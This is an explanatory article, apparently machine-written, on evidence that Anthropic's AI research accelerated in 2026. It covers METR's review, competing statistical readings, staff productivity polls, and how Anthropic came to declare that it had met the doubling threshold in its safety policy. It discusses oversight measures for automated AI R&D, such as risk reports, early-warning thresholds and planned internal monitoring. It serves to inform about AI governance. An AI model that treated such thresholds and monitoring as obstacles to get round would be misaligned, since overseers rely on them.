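Todd looked for an acceleration in revenue as well as in test scores. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, total growth speeds up even if neither company's rate changes.

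By November, more models were available as evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

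The blog thezvi notes that the public models alone could show one step up at Mythos and no change of slope, a reading that the unreleased models rule out. The best evidence for a lasting change in the growth rate thus comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic could test. These models may also add less information than their number suggests. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, observes that two of the unreleased versions share dates with public models, and infers that each pair came from the same initial training run.

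### A jump and a slope

The philosopher Toby Ord attributes part of the speed-up to a one-off jump in ability, because Mythos came from a much larger training run and larger runs usually bring such jumps. Allowing for the jump leaves a smaller increase in the slope. dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's chart under similar assumptions.

| Treatment of the scores | Growth rate compared with before |
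|---|---|
| METR, one steeper line from October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| dprkay, a jump at Mythos and a new slope ten weeks later | 1.69 times |
| dprkay, a jump at Mythos and a new slope at once | 1.63 times |
| Ord, a one-off jump at Mythos | 1.4 times |

The first and last rows can both fit the past year, but they imply different amounts of progress in the next one. At METR's rate, the index gains about 29 points in a year. At Ord's rate, it gains about 21, and a jump of roughly 8 points would make up the difference. On either reading, Anthropic made about two years of progress in the past year. For the next year, Ord's reading implies only about 1.4 years of progress unless there is another jump.

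dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. The error bars on individual scores are large enough that dprkay also takes seriously the possibility that the apparent pattern is noise. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. METR does say that the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Readers can reasonably give that some weight, but they cannot check whether the hidden evidence distinguishes a jump from a steeper slope.

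### Why METR credits AI assistance

The obvious alternative explanation is more compute. Anthropic has been using more, but steady exponential growth in compute would only keep the index rising in a straight line. The line would steepen only if compute grew at a faster percentage rate than before. METR saw the figures and is confident that no such acceleration caused the speed-up. This is a good answer to the claim that faster scaling changed the slope, but a weaker one to Ord, because one unusually large run can raise the scores without a lasting change in compute growth.

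METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025, but that AI assistance accounts for most of it now. Its best guess is about 80%, though this is very uncertain. If the present rate is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Most of the reasoning behind the 80% was redacted, but Rodriguez summarises the public part. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. Meanwhile, AI's role has grown. Early in 2026 Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research from start to finish, and by August it did about a quarter, under human supervision.

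Some of Anthropic's researchers were less sure that AI was the main cause. By dprkay's count, the report quotes 11 researchers, two of whom mentioned hiring, and one of those two called it the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

METR's account also weakens the popular argument that AI caused the speed-up because Claude's coding improved at about the same time. If other causes explain much of the speed-up in late 2025, that timing is poor evidence for AI as the cause. AI assistance may have become the main cause later, without producing a second visible change in the trend of the scores.

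The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposes a cause that could have lasted: training models to reason on a large scale. On this reading, each company sped up once, and Anthropic's break would be the effect of this training, arriving about a year later than at OpenAI. Epoch AI's public index also shows Anthropic's models improving faster in late 2025, so the break does not depend on Anthropic's private benchmarks. The index shows no such change for Anthropic in 2024, when OpenAI's rate roughly doubled and raised the rate at the industry's frontier.

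This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation, because reasoning training could also raise the growth rate for a long time. But Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could already reason at length, in February 2025, so this explanation would have to account for the eight months before the faster growth appeared. If large-scale reasoning training caused a single change of slope, the line should now stay roughly straight, whereas if AI assistance is the main cause and is still growing, the line should steepen again. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further, which slightly favours its own explanation.

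The speed-up also looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with those of its rivals. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but came away convinced. His check supports the existence of a speed-up more than any particular explanation for it.

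### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive in October. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. According to Infobae, two of METR's reasons are that people answered with little effort and that faster individual work does not translate directly into a faster company. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait days for an experiment to finish. In May, METR (2026) had made related criticisms of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing the survey's sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

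An earlier claim that Mythos made employees four times as productive had met similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defined the figure strictly, to mean that Anthropic would find its AI as useful as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, including time spent thinking and in meetings. The post described this as very unlikely.

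Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, but only under the strong assumptions that each line was as useful and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the calculation.

Cotra, who did not see the unredacted report, reasons in the other direction, asking how much faster researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. Her argument has three steps.

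- Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If they used to supply half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, she uses a range of two to three.
- Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain needs four to nine times as much labour.
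- Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. This brings her estimate to about tenfold.

Cotra notes that this is close to the staff's answer of twelve. The match is less impressive than it looks, because modest changes to her assumptions change the result a lot. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, and algorithms used to supply half of it, algorithms must now improve 1.8 times as fast. That requires only a 3.2-fold rise in labour, before the adjustment for easy ideas.

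All these figures concern work that raises scores on tasks with checkable answers, and METR warns that the AECI's focus on such tasks may exaggerate the speed-up. Naam, who found much slower gains in OpenAI's everyday research, would expect this exaggeration. But the index can also miss real gains. Rodriguez reports that METR observed hardly any acceleration in mathematics scores, even while AI has been solving Millennium Prize problems.

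### A threshold of two

The size of the speed-up matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. In August, the company said in its public risk report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

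In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

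In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the documents to say that it had met it. According to Rodriguez, the company based this on both what it expected from its next models and how fast it was already progressing.

Because the policy counts expected progress, Anthropic did not have to determine whether the observed ratio was above two. The benchmark data could not have settled the question, since the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above two. METR's ratio also differs from the policy's, because METR compares recent growth with the average over 19 months, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. If Anthropic sustained growth faster than METR's average in that earlier period, the policy's ratio would be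 lower than METR's.

Rodriguez explains that Anthropic had planned, by the time the threshold was met, to make its models much harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. After the filing, the company said only that it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish had already promised a separate report on the pace of progress, the company's position under its safety policy, and new security measures.

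A rule that counts expected progress has a clear safety advantage, because strong statistical proof of a break can take years, and precautions might then come too late. Its weakness is that when the obligations begin can depend on a company's forecast about models that outsiders cannot examine.
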